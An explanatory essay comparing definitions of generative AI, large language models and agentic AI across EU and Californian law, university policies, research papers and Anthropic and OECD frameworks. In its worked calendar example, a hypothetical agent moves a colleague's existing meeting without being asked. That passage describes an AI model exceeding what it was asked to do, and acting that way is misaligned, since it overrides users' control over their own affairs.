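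The EU's concern with deception also explains which output it exempts from marking. The European Commission says the transparency rules are meant to reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation, and it excludes output that has little to do with those risks. Providers don't have to mark messages that pass only between machines, or source code, even though the comments in code are prose written for people. Technical instructions that a company generates for a limited group of its own staff can also go unmarked, as long as safeguards keep them inside the company.

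Article 50(2) is therefore a poor source for a general definition of "generative AI". It does not cover models that write only software, which almost everyone would call generative.

### Standard editing, from commas to skin color

Much ordinary software now uses AI both to write and to edit, so Article 50(2) has to separate the two. It exempts a system from the marking requirement to the extent that it assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting grammar or adjusting the format. An edit that materially changes the meaning, style or intent goes beyond standard editing. The exemption applies to each output separately, so if someone has a chatbot fix the commas in a letter, the result needs no mark, even though the chatbot could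 have written the whole letter.

The Commission exempts a German machine translation of an English novel from marking, although almost none of its words were in the original. A one-page summary of the same novel needs a mark, even if many of its phrases come straight from the book. The requirement therefore doesn't depend on how many words are new. The Commission probably reasons that a translation keeps the author's meaning while a summary selects from it. But its criterion also includes style, and a literary translator would probably deny that style survives machine translation, so the blanket exemption looks generous by the Commission's own standard.

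The laws can be compared more closely on photo retouching, because California has its own exemption. SB 1000 contains a closed list of eight "minor modifications", including cropping, sharpening, scaling and "a change to brightness, contrast, or color". The table shows how each law treats a given edit made by a generative system.

| Edit | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cropping or sharpening | No mark | No mark |
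| Turning a black-and-white photograph into a color one | No mark | Probably no mark, as a change to color |
| Deleting the background | No mark | Mark |
| Filling in pixels to change the picture's proportions | No mark | Mark |
| Changing the color of a person's skin | Mark | No mark, on a literal reading |
| Removing a person so that the picture's meaning changes | Mark | Mark |

An EU provider doesn't have to mark a picture that was widened by filling in pixels, even though this adds scenery the camera never recorded. A Californian provider does, but could apparently let users change a person's skin color without a mark. That seems to be an unintended result of listing operations instead of effects. The list is still practical, because software can record that it changed an image's color more easily than it can judge whether it changed the image's meaning.

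### College rules

Universities care about output because they want to know whether a student did the work. Robert Morris University's *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines generative AI as systems that can generate text, computer code, images, audio or video, and gives ChatGPT, Claude and others as examples. The policy excludes "standard, non-generative spell-checkers", traditional search engines and basic calculators. But it covers grammar and sentence-structure checkers, which it lists as "integrated AI", meaning AI features inside ordinary software.

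Students at Robert Morris may not use AI in a course whose syllabus doesn't mention it. There, they may let an old-fashioned spell-checker correct "recieve" but may not accept a grammar checker's advice to move a comma. The European Commission treats both corrections as standard editing. Students also can't easily check whether a spell-checker falls under the university's exclusion. One that looks words up in a dictionary is clearly non-generative, but one that runs on a language model, which can generate text, may underline the same word and suggest the same correction. A list of permitted corrections would be easier to follow than a list of permitted tools.

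Robert Morris University also treats translation differently. It lets students whose first language isn't English use AI translation during lectures and discussions, but not in assessments unless the instructor allows it. This makes sense because an examiner may be grading the student's choice of words, whereas a reader of a translated news story mainly wants the facts.

The University of Memphis business college uses a broader definition. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) covers AI that can create "new content and ideas", and students must acknowledge any use of it in writing or by citation. Because the definition depends on what a tool can do, a student who asks ChatGPT only to check spelling must acknowledge it, even though this adds nothing new to the essay. The EU and California also decide which systems to regulate by what the systems can do, but unlike the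 Memphis policy, both exempt minor changes.

### Tools at the edge

The European Commission says a recommender that only selects or ranks existing items falls outside Article 50(2) because it creates nothing new. If a film service's recommender also writes a paragraph on why a viewer would enjoy each film, that paragraph is synthetic text and needs a mark, but the ranking still doesn't. A fixed phrase with a film title inserted would probably need no mark, since filling in a blank is close to the simple data processing that the Commission excludes.

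California's laws classify the same service differently. An Assembly committee used a film recommender as its example of predictive AI, but a recommender that can also write explanations arguably meets AB 2013's definition of generative AI, and its developer may have to document its training data. Pillsbury lists shopping assistants and conversational product search among the services the law could affect. The AI Transparency Act would not require the explanations to be marked, because they are text.

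A model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence is hard to classify for another reason. The model estimates the protein's actual shape, which matches the European Commission's account of a prediction. But the output is also a detailed object that may never have been recorded before, and it resembles the known structures in the training data. AB 2013 gives text, images, video and audio only as examples of content, so on a literal reading a predicted structure could qualify. Article 50(2) almost certainly doesn't apply, because the output is a set of atom positions and the European Commission doesn't require marks on comparable data, such as the point clouds and meshes that software uses to draw 3-D images.

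A model that designs proteins not found in nature is easier to call generative, because no existing protein determines whether its answer is right. This suggests limiting "new content" to output that has no correct answer in advance. That limit works for the protein models, and it excludes spam filters, whose labels are right or wrong. It works less well for translation, where a sentence has several good versions and many more bad ones.

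Autocomplete is hard to classify by its output. The Commission's marking rule excludes short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols, such as single words and image captions, but sets no maximum length. The rule covers an e-mail program that drafts a whole reply but not a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. An e-mail program that offers to finish a sentence is an unclear case. Someone could accept 300 one-word suggestions in a row and publish a short article composed largely by software, even though no single suggestion was long enough to need a mark. A chatbot also builds its answers one token at a time, but the software accepts each token automatically.

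The general objection is that "new content" has no clear lower limit. A spam filter that labels a message "spam" adds a word that wasn't there before. Excluding single words sensibly rules out the filter, but a limit on length doesn't explain what makes content new. The Commission's line between extracting and summarizing information is similarly unclear. AI that extracts data from documents and arranges it is outside Article 50(2) unless it also summarizes, and a table of a contract's main terms could be described as either extraction or summary.

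This vagueness is a bigger problem under some rules than others. A company that isn't sure whether Article 50(2) applies can mark the output anyway and avoid the risk of a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if every company did this for corrections as small as a comma, readers would learn very little from the marks. A student at Robert Morris who isn't sure whether a spell-checker is generative has to ask the instructor or turn it off.

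## Where large language models fit

A spell-checker that runs on a large language model (LLM) is hard to classify partly because many policies treat every LLM as generative AI. The glossary in the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) of Carmarthenshire County Council in Wales calls LLMs "a subset of GenAI" and defines generative AI as AI designed to create new content from patterns learned in large datasets. This fits ChatGPT and Claude, but some LLMs never write anything for the people who use them. "LLM" mostly describes how developers built a model, while "generative AI" in the council's sense describes what a tool is for.

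### How developers build an LLM

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has documented how it built its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two more stages before the base model is finished: midtraining on a smaller, more selective collection of text, and an extension that lets the model handle longer documents.

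A base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Wales?", it might add four more quiz questions. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from requests followed by good answers. In preference tuning, developers supply two answers to the same request and adjust the model to make the better one more likely.

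Reinforcement learning comes last. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of developing Olmo 3, describes two programs. One runs the current model to answer many problems, and the other adjusts the model's parameters based on the answers' scores. The rewards are "verifiable", meaning software can check an answer, such as the solution to a math problem. Producing the answers took most of the time and energy.

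A base model approximates the distribution of its training text, as the statistical definition requires. Later training with reinforcement learning shifts the model's probabilities toward answers that earn rewards, so they no longer match any collection of documents. The statistical definition, read strictly, therefore fits the base model better than the finished chatbot.

### Models that fill in hidden words

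Google released BERT in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by hiding 15% of the tokens in each passage and having it predict them from the words on both sides. In "The council ___ the application because the roof was too high", the words after the gap suggest "rejected". A model that works from left to right has to fill the gap before it reaches those words.

To make BERT a classifier, Devlin and colleagues added one output layer, which turns BERT's numerical summary of a text into a score for each label, and continued training on labeled examples. Starting from the pretrained network, anyone could reproduce the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google AI processor. The classifier returns a label, not prose. Engineers call networks like BERT encoders, and call left-to-right networks, which can generate text, decoders.

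BERT is a counterexample to the council's claim only if it is an LLM. The larger version has 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion words, which was large in 2018, but the smaller Olmo 3 model has about 20 times as many parameters. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, reserve "LLM" for decoders with instruction tuning, which excludes BERT. Other writers call any large network trained on text an LLM. By that definition, a junk-mail filter built on BERT contains an LLM but isn't generative AI in the council's sense. A glossary can use either meaning but should state which one.

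Engineers still use encoders to search document collections, filter LLM training text, and score answers during reinforcement learning. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes them as essential for "non-generative applications". Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, comparable to what many LLMs get. The encoders stopped improving on classification and search after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, while a decoder of similar size kept improving on multiple-choice questions.

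The Ettin project isolated the effect of the training method by building encoders and decoders with matching sizes, data and training recipes. According to *NeoMME* (2026), the encoders did better at classification and search, and the decoders did better at generating text. Developers can also convert a trained decoder into an encoder. A method called LLM2Vec lets each token draw on the words after it as well as those before, then trains the model further as an encoder. A company could therefore turn the model behind a chatbot into a search tool that doesn't generate text.

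### Diffusion models and models of images and sound

Filling in hidden words can also produce text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which begins an answer as a row of hidden tokens. The network predicts all of them at once, and the program replaces them with words over a series of steps. The training resembles BERT's, except that the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order, a task hard for models trained only to continue text forward.

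Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from random words instead of blanks. It refines a block of 256 tokens in parallel, in about 12 passes on average, and then moves on to the next block. In the report's simplified two-word example, "blue moon" becomes "dark cloud" and then "red sunset". On one Nvidia H100 processor, the model produces about 1,500 tokens a second. Google made it by further training Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right LLM, and it can still write one token at a time with a small loss of quality. If an LLM had to predict the next token, DiffusionGemma would count as one only when writing one token at a time.

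Many current models are trained on more than language. The Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained its MiMo-V2.6 family of models on text alone, then on data that included images, video and audio. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 26 trillion tokens for the text stage and 22 trillion for the mixed stage of the Flash version, compared with 27 trillion and 3 trillion for the Pro version. People still call such models LLMs, although the council's phrase "understanding and generating human language" leaves out much of what they can process.

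Image and video generators are generative AI but not LLMs. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), for example, describes a system that generates video with matching sound. Such systems are consistent with the council's claim that LLMs are a subset of generative AI. They are a problem only for policies that use "LLM" and "generative AI" as synonyms.

### LLMs that return only a label

Content-safety classifiers, which check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, are a harder case for the claim because no one disputes that they are LLMs. Meta made one, Llama Guard 3, by further training Llama 3.1, an LLM with 8 billion parameters. It labels each message safe or unsafe across 14 categories of hazard, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for messages that could be judged safe or unsafe depending on the safety policy, according to the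 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

Llama Guard generates text in a narrow sense. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that it writes out its verdict and, for unsafe content, the categories violated. But this is a weak reason to call it generative AI, because an encoder with an added output layer could give the same verdict without generating text, and the chatbot would block the same messages.

The statistical definition leads to a different answer again, because it can count a system as generative even when its user receives only a label. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes existing guard models as discriminative and proposes a generative alternative, similar to the classifiers that Li and colleagues built from text generators. The program hides a reply, compares how well the model can reconstruct it under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and gives the user only a safety verdict.

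### One model for both jobs

An LLM doesn't need special training to act as a classifier, because a user can describe the labels in a prompt. Two studies compared this approach with small encoders trained for each task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) used four standard English datasets: film reviews and short phrases marked positive or negative, news stories sorted by topic, and encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) used sentences collected from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists. Two people independently labeled the feeling in each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and the study kept the 3,189 sentences on which they agreed.

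Both studies report macro-F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and weights every label equally. In the table, a perfect score is 100.

| Task | Best trained encoder | Best prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 94.8 (RoBERTa) | 96.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Short phrases, 2 labels | 94.4 (BERT) | 94.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| News topics, 4 labels | 94.6 (RoBERTa) | 91.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
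| Encyclopedia entries, 14 labels | 99.4 (BERT) | 98.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Nepali tweets, 3 labels | 87.7 (NepBERTa) | 89.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Nepali tweets, 5 labels | 73.4 (IndicBERTv2) | 83.8 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The gap on the three-label Nepali task is not statistically significant. On the five-label task, which separates strong feelings from mild ones, Claude probably did better because the encoders had so few extreme examples to learn from. Only 14 training sentences were marked strongly negative by both annotators. Encoders still did better where the labels followed a fixed scheme and examples were plentiful, as with the 120,000 news stories. They were also far cheaper. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 prices, labeling a million film reviews would cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $843 with GPT-4o.

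GPT-4o's answers in these tests averaged one token each. For each answer, the model typically predicted the next token once, which is a kind of classification. The only difference when it writes an essay is that the software repeats this step many times.

A prompted LLM still differs from a trained classifier because its design doesn't restrict it to the list of labels. In tests on South Slavic languages by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, made up labels for 8% of news articles. Most of the other models that made up labels did so less than 1% of the time. An encoder with an output layer can't do this because it only scores the labels it was given.

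LLM scores can also be too coarse for some classification work. *VRLLM* (2026) tested leading models on 10,000 financial transactions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models but still fell well short of production requirements. It produced only 266 distinct scores, and Claude Fable 5.1 produced 114, which leaves a company few places to set the cutoff for an alert. The paper's remedy is to train LLMs on labeled transactions, which turns a text generator into a specialized classifier, much as Meta did with Llama Guard.

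### Foundation models and general-purpose AI models

Some policies avoid the problem by using terms that don't depend on output. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their examples included BERT as well as the text generator GPT-3. *NeoMME* and *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* both use "foundation" in their titles, the first for an encoder and the second for video generators. The Biden administration's rescinded order on AI regulated a narrower group, "dual-use foundation models", meaning those with at least tens of billions of parameters and abilities that could pose a serious security risk.

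The EU AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Under Article 3(63), such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the provider releases it. Recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example of a GPAI model, so the Act doesn't treat the two terms as equivalent.

Generality is hard for a company to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test with two parts:

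- Training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose computation because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. An annex to the guidelines gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. That matches a common rule of thumb:

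operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

The model is therefore below the threshold, even though Recital 98 associates generality with models of at least a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold in the Commission's working paper was 10^22, which the model would have exceeded. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its smaller reference models, which noncommercial groups had trained for research, weren't representative of what the Act should cover.

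By the same arithmetic, the larger UltraBERT encoder, with 380 million parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 4.6 × 10^21 operations to train, not counting the bigger model from which Park and colleagues derived it. It also doesn't generate language, so it fails both parts of the test.

Passing the test isn't conclusive, and neither is failing it. A model below the threshold is still a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it is general enough, and one above it is not if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission illustrates this with models trained on 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

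| Model trained only for | Does it meet the indicative test? | GPAI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or video games | No, it generates no language, images or video from text | No |
| Modeling weather or physical systems | No, for the same reason | No |
| Turning speech into text | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Turning text into speech | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Sharpening images or filling in missing parts | Yes | No, too narrow |
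| Generating music or sound effects | Yes | No, too narrow |

The fourth row shows the difference between "GPAI" and "generative AI" most clearly. A speech synthesizer produces artificial audio, which Article 50(2) of the Act covers, so its provider may have to mark the output without having any of the duties of a GPAI provider. Those duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act also presumes that a GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and adds duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk based on criteria that include their autonomy. Its AI Office began enforcing the GPAI rules on August 2, 2026.

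These rules apply to the model's provider regardless of how customers use the model. If a bank uses a GPAI model only to sort complaints, the provider must still document the model. A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually become a GPAI provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training computation, and turning an LLM into a safety classifier normally takes far less.

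Whether an LLM counts as generative AI depends on the system it is used in, because the same weights can serve different purposes. Most LLMs that the public uses are generative AI, and the Welsh council's glossary would be accurate if it claimed only that. Suppose a council runs one LLM in two programs, one that drafts replies to residents and one that tags incoming e-mails as complaints or requests. The first program is generative AI under any definition based on output, but the second returns only a label. A policy that covers both because LLMs are "a subset of GenAI" will cover the second program but not a tagger built on BERT that does the same job.

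It still makes practical sense to treat the two taggers differently, because the LLM could return a tag that isn't on the council's list, and an employee could make it write replies by changing a few lines of its instructions. The BERT tagger would need a different model to write replies.

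## Agentic AI defined by how the system is built

Suppose the council that has two programs using one LLM, one to draft replies and one to tag e-mails, adds a third that looks up a resident's account, issues a refund and closes the complaint. Most people would call the third program agentic because it takes actions, even though it runs on the same weights as the other two. But people disagree about what a program must contain to be agentic. Engineers at AI companies usually look for a model that runs in a loop with tools. The OECD and some European bodies reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together, so the refund program might not qualify.

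Many writers don't say which meaning they intend. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that most people who use the word "agents" assume that everyone else shares their definition.

### A model in a loop

An LLM only produces tokens. To act, it needs software around it that treats some of those tokens as instructions. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what input it takes. When the model's output contains a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, meaning all the text that the model receives as input. Then it runs the model again:

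```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains a tool call:
        result = run(tool call)
        context = context + output + result
    otherwise:
        show output to the user and stop
```

The limit of 20 is a stopping condition that keeps the model from running forever if it gets stuck. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the context grows.

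To see what the loop adds, suppose an employee types, "Find half an hour next week for me, Priya and Tom, and book it." A chatbot without tools runs the model once. It can write an invitation, but the employee has to check the calendars and send it.

In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the steps in advance. The model picks out the attendees' names, the meeting length and the week from the request. Ordinary code then looks up the names, reads the calendars and finds the first gap that everyone shares. The model writes the invitation and the code sends it. If nothing unusual happens, the program books the meeting with two runs of the model. If the company employs two Toms, or nobody shares a free half-hour, the program does whatever the programmer specified for that case, which may be to stop with an error message.

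An agent has the loop above and tools for searching contacts and e-mail and for reading and changing calendars. It might proceed like this:

| Run of the model | Tool call in the output | Result that the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search contacts for "Tom" | One Tom in finance, one in sales |
| 2 | Search e-mail for Priya and Tom | A recent budget discussion with Priya and the Tom in finance |
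| 3 | Read the three calendars | No shared gap |
| 4 | Read the details of existing meetings | The employee and Priya have a weekly catch-up on Thursday at 2, when Tom is free |
| 5 | Move this week's catch-up to Friday | Done |
| 6 | Book the budget meeting for Thursday at 2 | Done |
| 7 | None, only a message reporting what happened | The loop ends |

The output of each run, not a programmer, determined the next step in this sequence, and the agent solved a problem that stopped the workflow. It also moved a meeting without being asked, which the developer could have prevented by leaving out the tool for changing existing events. All three programs could use the same model, so the differences come entirely from the surrounding code and its permissions.

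### Anthropic's workflows and agents

The distinction between the second and third programs comes from *Building effective agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2024. It defines a workflow as a system in which "predefined code paths" direct the models and tools, and an agent as one in which the LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a rule written for agentic systems would cover the fixed meeting workflow, but a rule for agents would not.

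Under this distinction, a system is an agent only if the model's output selects the next step. A loop alone isn't enough. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, one LLM writes a draft and another criticizes it, and this repeats until the draft is good enough. It is a workflow because the code fixes what happens in each round. Using tools isn't enough either, since the meeting workflow reads calendars and sends invitations but is still a workflow.

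That condition can be met to different extents, which makes some systems hard to classify. In the pattern Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central LLM divides a task into parts, gives them to other LLMs and combines their results. The central model works out the parts for each task, but Anthropic still classes the pattern as a workflow, presumably because the code fixes the order of dividing, delegating and combining. If a developer let the central model delegate a second time after seeing the results, the system would be very close to an agent.

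Anthropic later simplified its definition. By October 2025, its *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defined agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and the company reported that its customers and the wider field were converging on this idea. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) leaves the loop out of the definition and describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

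Anthropic changed the definition because its 2026 study examined requests from thousands of business customers, and it had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same session. It could see individual tool calls but not loops, so it based the definition on tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those tool calls. Anthropic points out that its method gives extra weight to tasks that need many calls, such as editing file after file, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all agents write software.

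The shorter 2026 definition also covers more systems. In 2024 Anthropic treated a model with access to search and other tools as the building block of agentic systems. Under the 2026 definition, a chatbot that searches the web before answering is arguably an agent, because the search calls outside software. Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so a policy that distinguishes "chatbots" from "agents" may be separating two uses of the same product.

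### Agentic AI as several agents

The other structural definition makes "agentic AI" a narrower term than "AI agent". Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, describe an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to do a well-defined task. In agentic AI, several specialized agents divide up a larger goal, communicate and share memory. The paper compares a smart thermostat with a smart home. The thermostat keeps a house at the chosen temperature. In the smart home, a weather agent warns of a heatwave, and an energy agent responds by cooling the house early, before electricity becomes expensive.

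Their thermostat example is odd because they also describe AI agents as systems driven by large language or image models, and a thermostat needs neither. Still, their comparison makes clear that coordination separates the two terms.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, adopted a similar distinction. The chapter on agentic AI in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) gives a medical example in which one agent analyzes scans, another retrieves patient records, a third combines the findings and suggests diagnoses, and a fourth coordinates the others. The chapter concludes that most existing products, which were individual agents for jobs such as writing code, "cannot be considered Agentic AI". The report's foreword, however, defines agentic AI without requiring multiple agents. It describes systems that can make decisions, act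 and achieve goals without constant human intervention, and presents coding assistants as an example of these abilities.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper released in February 2026, gives the most developed version. Its definitions also appear in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the organization's website:

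- **AI agents** are systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy. They pursue specific goals, use tools where these help, and adapt when inputs or circumstances change.
- **Agentic AI** "generally refers to" systems of several coordinated AI agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods. They work in less predictable environments with minimal human supervision.

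The two approaches classify versions of the meeting program differently.

| Version of the meeting program | Anthropic, December 2024 | OECD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Not an agentic system | Neither term |
| Fixed workflow | Agentic system, but not an agent | Unclear, because it acts but adapts very little |
| One model in a loop with tools | Agentic system and agent | AI agent, but generally not agentic AI |
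| Central LLM that assigns parts to worker LLMs in a fixed order | Agentic system, but not an agent | Possibly agentic AI |

In the last two rows, Anthropic considers the single looping model the more independent system, while the OECD's more demanding term could instead apply to the one Anthropic calls a workflow, if its workers count as agents.

To reach its definitions, the OECD compared 18 sources' definitions of AI agents with the elements of its own definition of an AI system. The trade publication PPC Land reports that all 18 mention objectives and outputs, which for agents are usually actions. Most also mention autonomy, while influence on the environment and adaptiveness are common but not universal. Many imply inference without stating it, and only 4 mention data and input.

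The figure for input is probably low because every AI system has input, so writers leave it out. Agents still need it, since the meeting agent would be useless without the calendars. The count therefore measures what people mention in a definition, which isn't always what an agent needs. It also covers definitions of AI agents, so it provides no evidence that "agentic AI" requires more than one agent.

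The OECD also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and the paper divides it into four levels according to a person's role in approving or stopping an action. Agency is the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. The paper gives a thermostat and a basic autonomous vehicle as examples of autonomy without agency.

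*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, instead illustrates agency with driverless vehicles. A passenger names a destination, and the vehicle works out how to get there and how to avoid accidents on the way. On this view, a system has agency if it chooses how to reach a goal, even when a person sets that goal. The meeting agent would therefore have agency, because the employee supplied only the goal. The OECD's phrase about forming goals independently sets a higher standard. If that standard excluded every system whose goal comes from a user, few commercial products would meet it. Neither of the OECD's two definitions uses the word "agency", so people can apply them without deciding which standard is right.

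The multi-agent definition has spread, but not all the organizations that use it reached it independently. The EDPS lists the paper by Sapkota and colleagues as further reading. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, cites both that paper and the OECD's. It describes multi-agent collaboration as common to all definitions of agentic AI, but Anthropic's definitions and several government ones don't require it.

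### Does the number of agents matter?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that defining agentic AI by the number of agents is a mistake. They examined eleven texts: the EU AI Act, the OECD and G7 principles, the US NIST risk framework, a working paper on AI and treaties by Maas and Olasunkanmi, a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and publications by the EDPS, the European Commission, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Singapore, New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales. They say that four of these, including the AI Act, don't define agentic AI at all. Of the seven that do, only the definitions from the EDPS and a European Commission report on the agentic AI industry require several agents.

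Their main objection is about risk, which depends on what a system's tools allow it to do. A single LLM that runs in a loop with permission to change a live database can do much more damage than a group of models that only send messages to one another. A rule that applies only to several coordinated agents would therefore miss the more dangerous system.

The meeting agent supports them. A developer could divide it into a contacts agent, a calendar agent and a coordinator, each running its own loop. Together they would have the same permissions as before and could reschedule the same catch-up, but under the OECD and EDPS definitions, the AI agent would have become agentic AI. Developers may make this kind of change for reasons unrelated to independence. Anthropic recommends sub-agents to save space in the context, since each one can use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000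 to 2,000. The main model can call a sub-agent as a tool, in which case the line of the pseudocode that runs a tool call would start another copy of the loop.

Osmond and Jego go too far, however, when they call the multi-agent definition technically inaccurate. Part of their evidence is that Anthropic's empirical work "establishes" tool use as the building block of agent behavior. That description comes from a footnote explaining the definition Anthropic adopted for its study because there was no agreed definition, so it was an assumption of the research rather than a result.

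The OECD's paper came out six weeks before *Mind the Gap*, which discusses the OECD's older AI principles but not this paper, so neither responds directly to the other. The OECD separates the terms because systems of coordinated agents can break up tasks and delegate them, run for longer and handle less predictable environments. They also have to negotiate and coordinate with people, institutions and other agents, which the OECD calls a "socio-technical paradigm".

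Most of these features don't depend on the number of agents. The single meeting agent broke its task into steps, dealt with an unexpected problem and rearranged two people's week. Delegation and negotiation do require another party. Sapkota and colleagues list problems this causes, such as agents working at cross-purposes and one agent's error spreading to others. If the agents belong to different companies, it is also harder to work out who is responsible for a bad result. These are good reasons to regulate coordination separately, but "multi-agent system" already describes it. Researchers used that term long before ChatGPT, for example for software that allocated supplies by auction. Reserving "agentic AI" for the same thing oddly implies that an AI agent isn't agentic.

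### Words such as "reason" and "decide"

Osmond and Jego also object to definitions that describe agents as reasoning, deciding, planning or learning. New Zealand's guidance, for instance, describes systems that make decisions and solve complex problems. In their view, an LLM predicts tokens, and other software turns some of those tokens into actions. They worry that regulators who accept such definitions will try to regulate the system's supposed reasoning and neglect things they could inspect, such as access permissions and the code that runs the loop.

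Osmond and Jego apply the same argument to memory. The guidance from New South Wales describes agents that learn continuously and remember past actions. In a typical agent, though, the weights never change, and the software saves text and later adds it to the context. Osmond and Jego fear that a regulator could demand a new assessment of a system because it has "learned", when nothing in it has changed. But saved text can change what an agent does. If the meeting agent stored a note that the Thursday catch-up is always movable, it might move the meeting every week even though its weights were the same, so a regulator would have reason to ask what the notes contain.

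Osmond and Jego's own definition uses some of the vocabulary they criticize. They built it from the documentation of Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. It describes a system that pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" and adapts its behavior to human feedback, though they object to the word "planning" in other definitions. It also leaves out the loop, which they elsewhere treat as what makes a system agentic. And it refers to access to tools, external systems "and other agents", which on a strict reading would bring back the requirement for several agents.

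These slips suggest that words for what a system does are hard to avoid. People can say that Deep Blue planned its moves without believing it was conscious. "Plan" and "decide" work well enough in a definition if they mean that the model's output selects the next step. That meaning is close to Anthropic's distinction between agents and workflows.

Osmond and Jego's advice to look at permissions is sound, but they overstate how firmly an agent's design controls it. They write that its behavior is "strictly bounded" by its standing instructions and tool permissions. Permissions do set a limit, since software can refuse a forbidden call, but standing instructions are only more text in the context. Osmond and Jego make this point themselves when they criticize Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal that agents check their own actions against treaties. They object that getting a model to check itself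 is prompt engineering, not a structural constraint.

Osmond and Jego's entry on Singapore is out of date. It relies on a general AI framework from 2020, which they fault for not defining agentic AI. Singapore published a separate framework for agentic AI on January 22, 2026, more than two months before the date on their paper, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the digital ministry. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarizes the new framework's definition as AI agents that can independently plan, reason and act to achieve objectives for users. Osmond and Jego would presumably object to "reason", but the summary doesn't require several agents, so the new framework would have helped their argument about counting agents.

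### Agents before language models

Both structural definitions usually assume that an agent contains an LLM, but the idea of an agent is much older. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, which Anthropic's 2026 study quotes, has a very broad definition. It counts as an agent anything that people can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, such as motors, to act on them. Both a robot and a thermostat qualify. The definition doesn't require an agent to be built in a particular way or to have learned anything.

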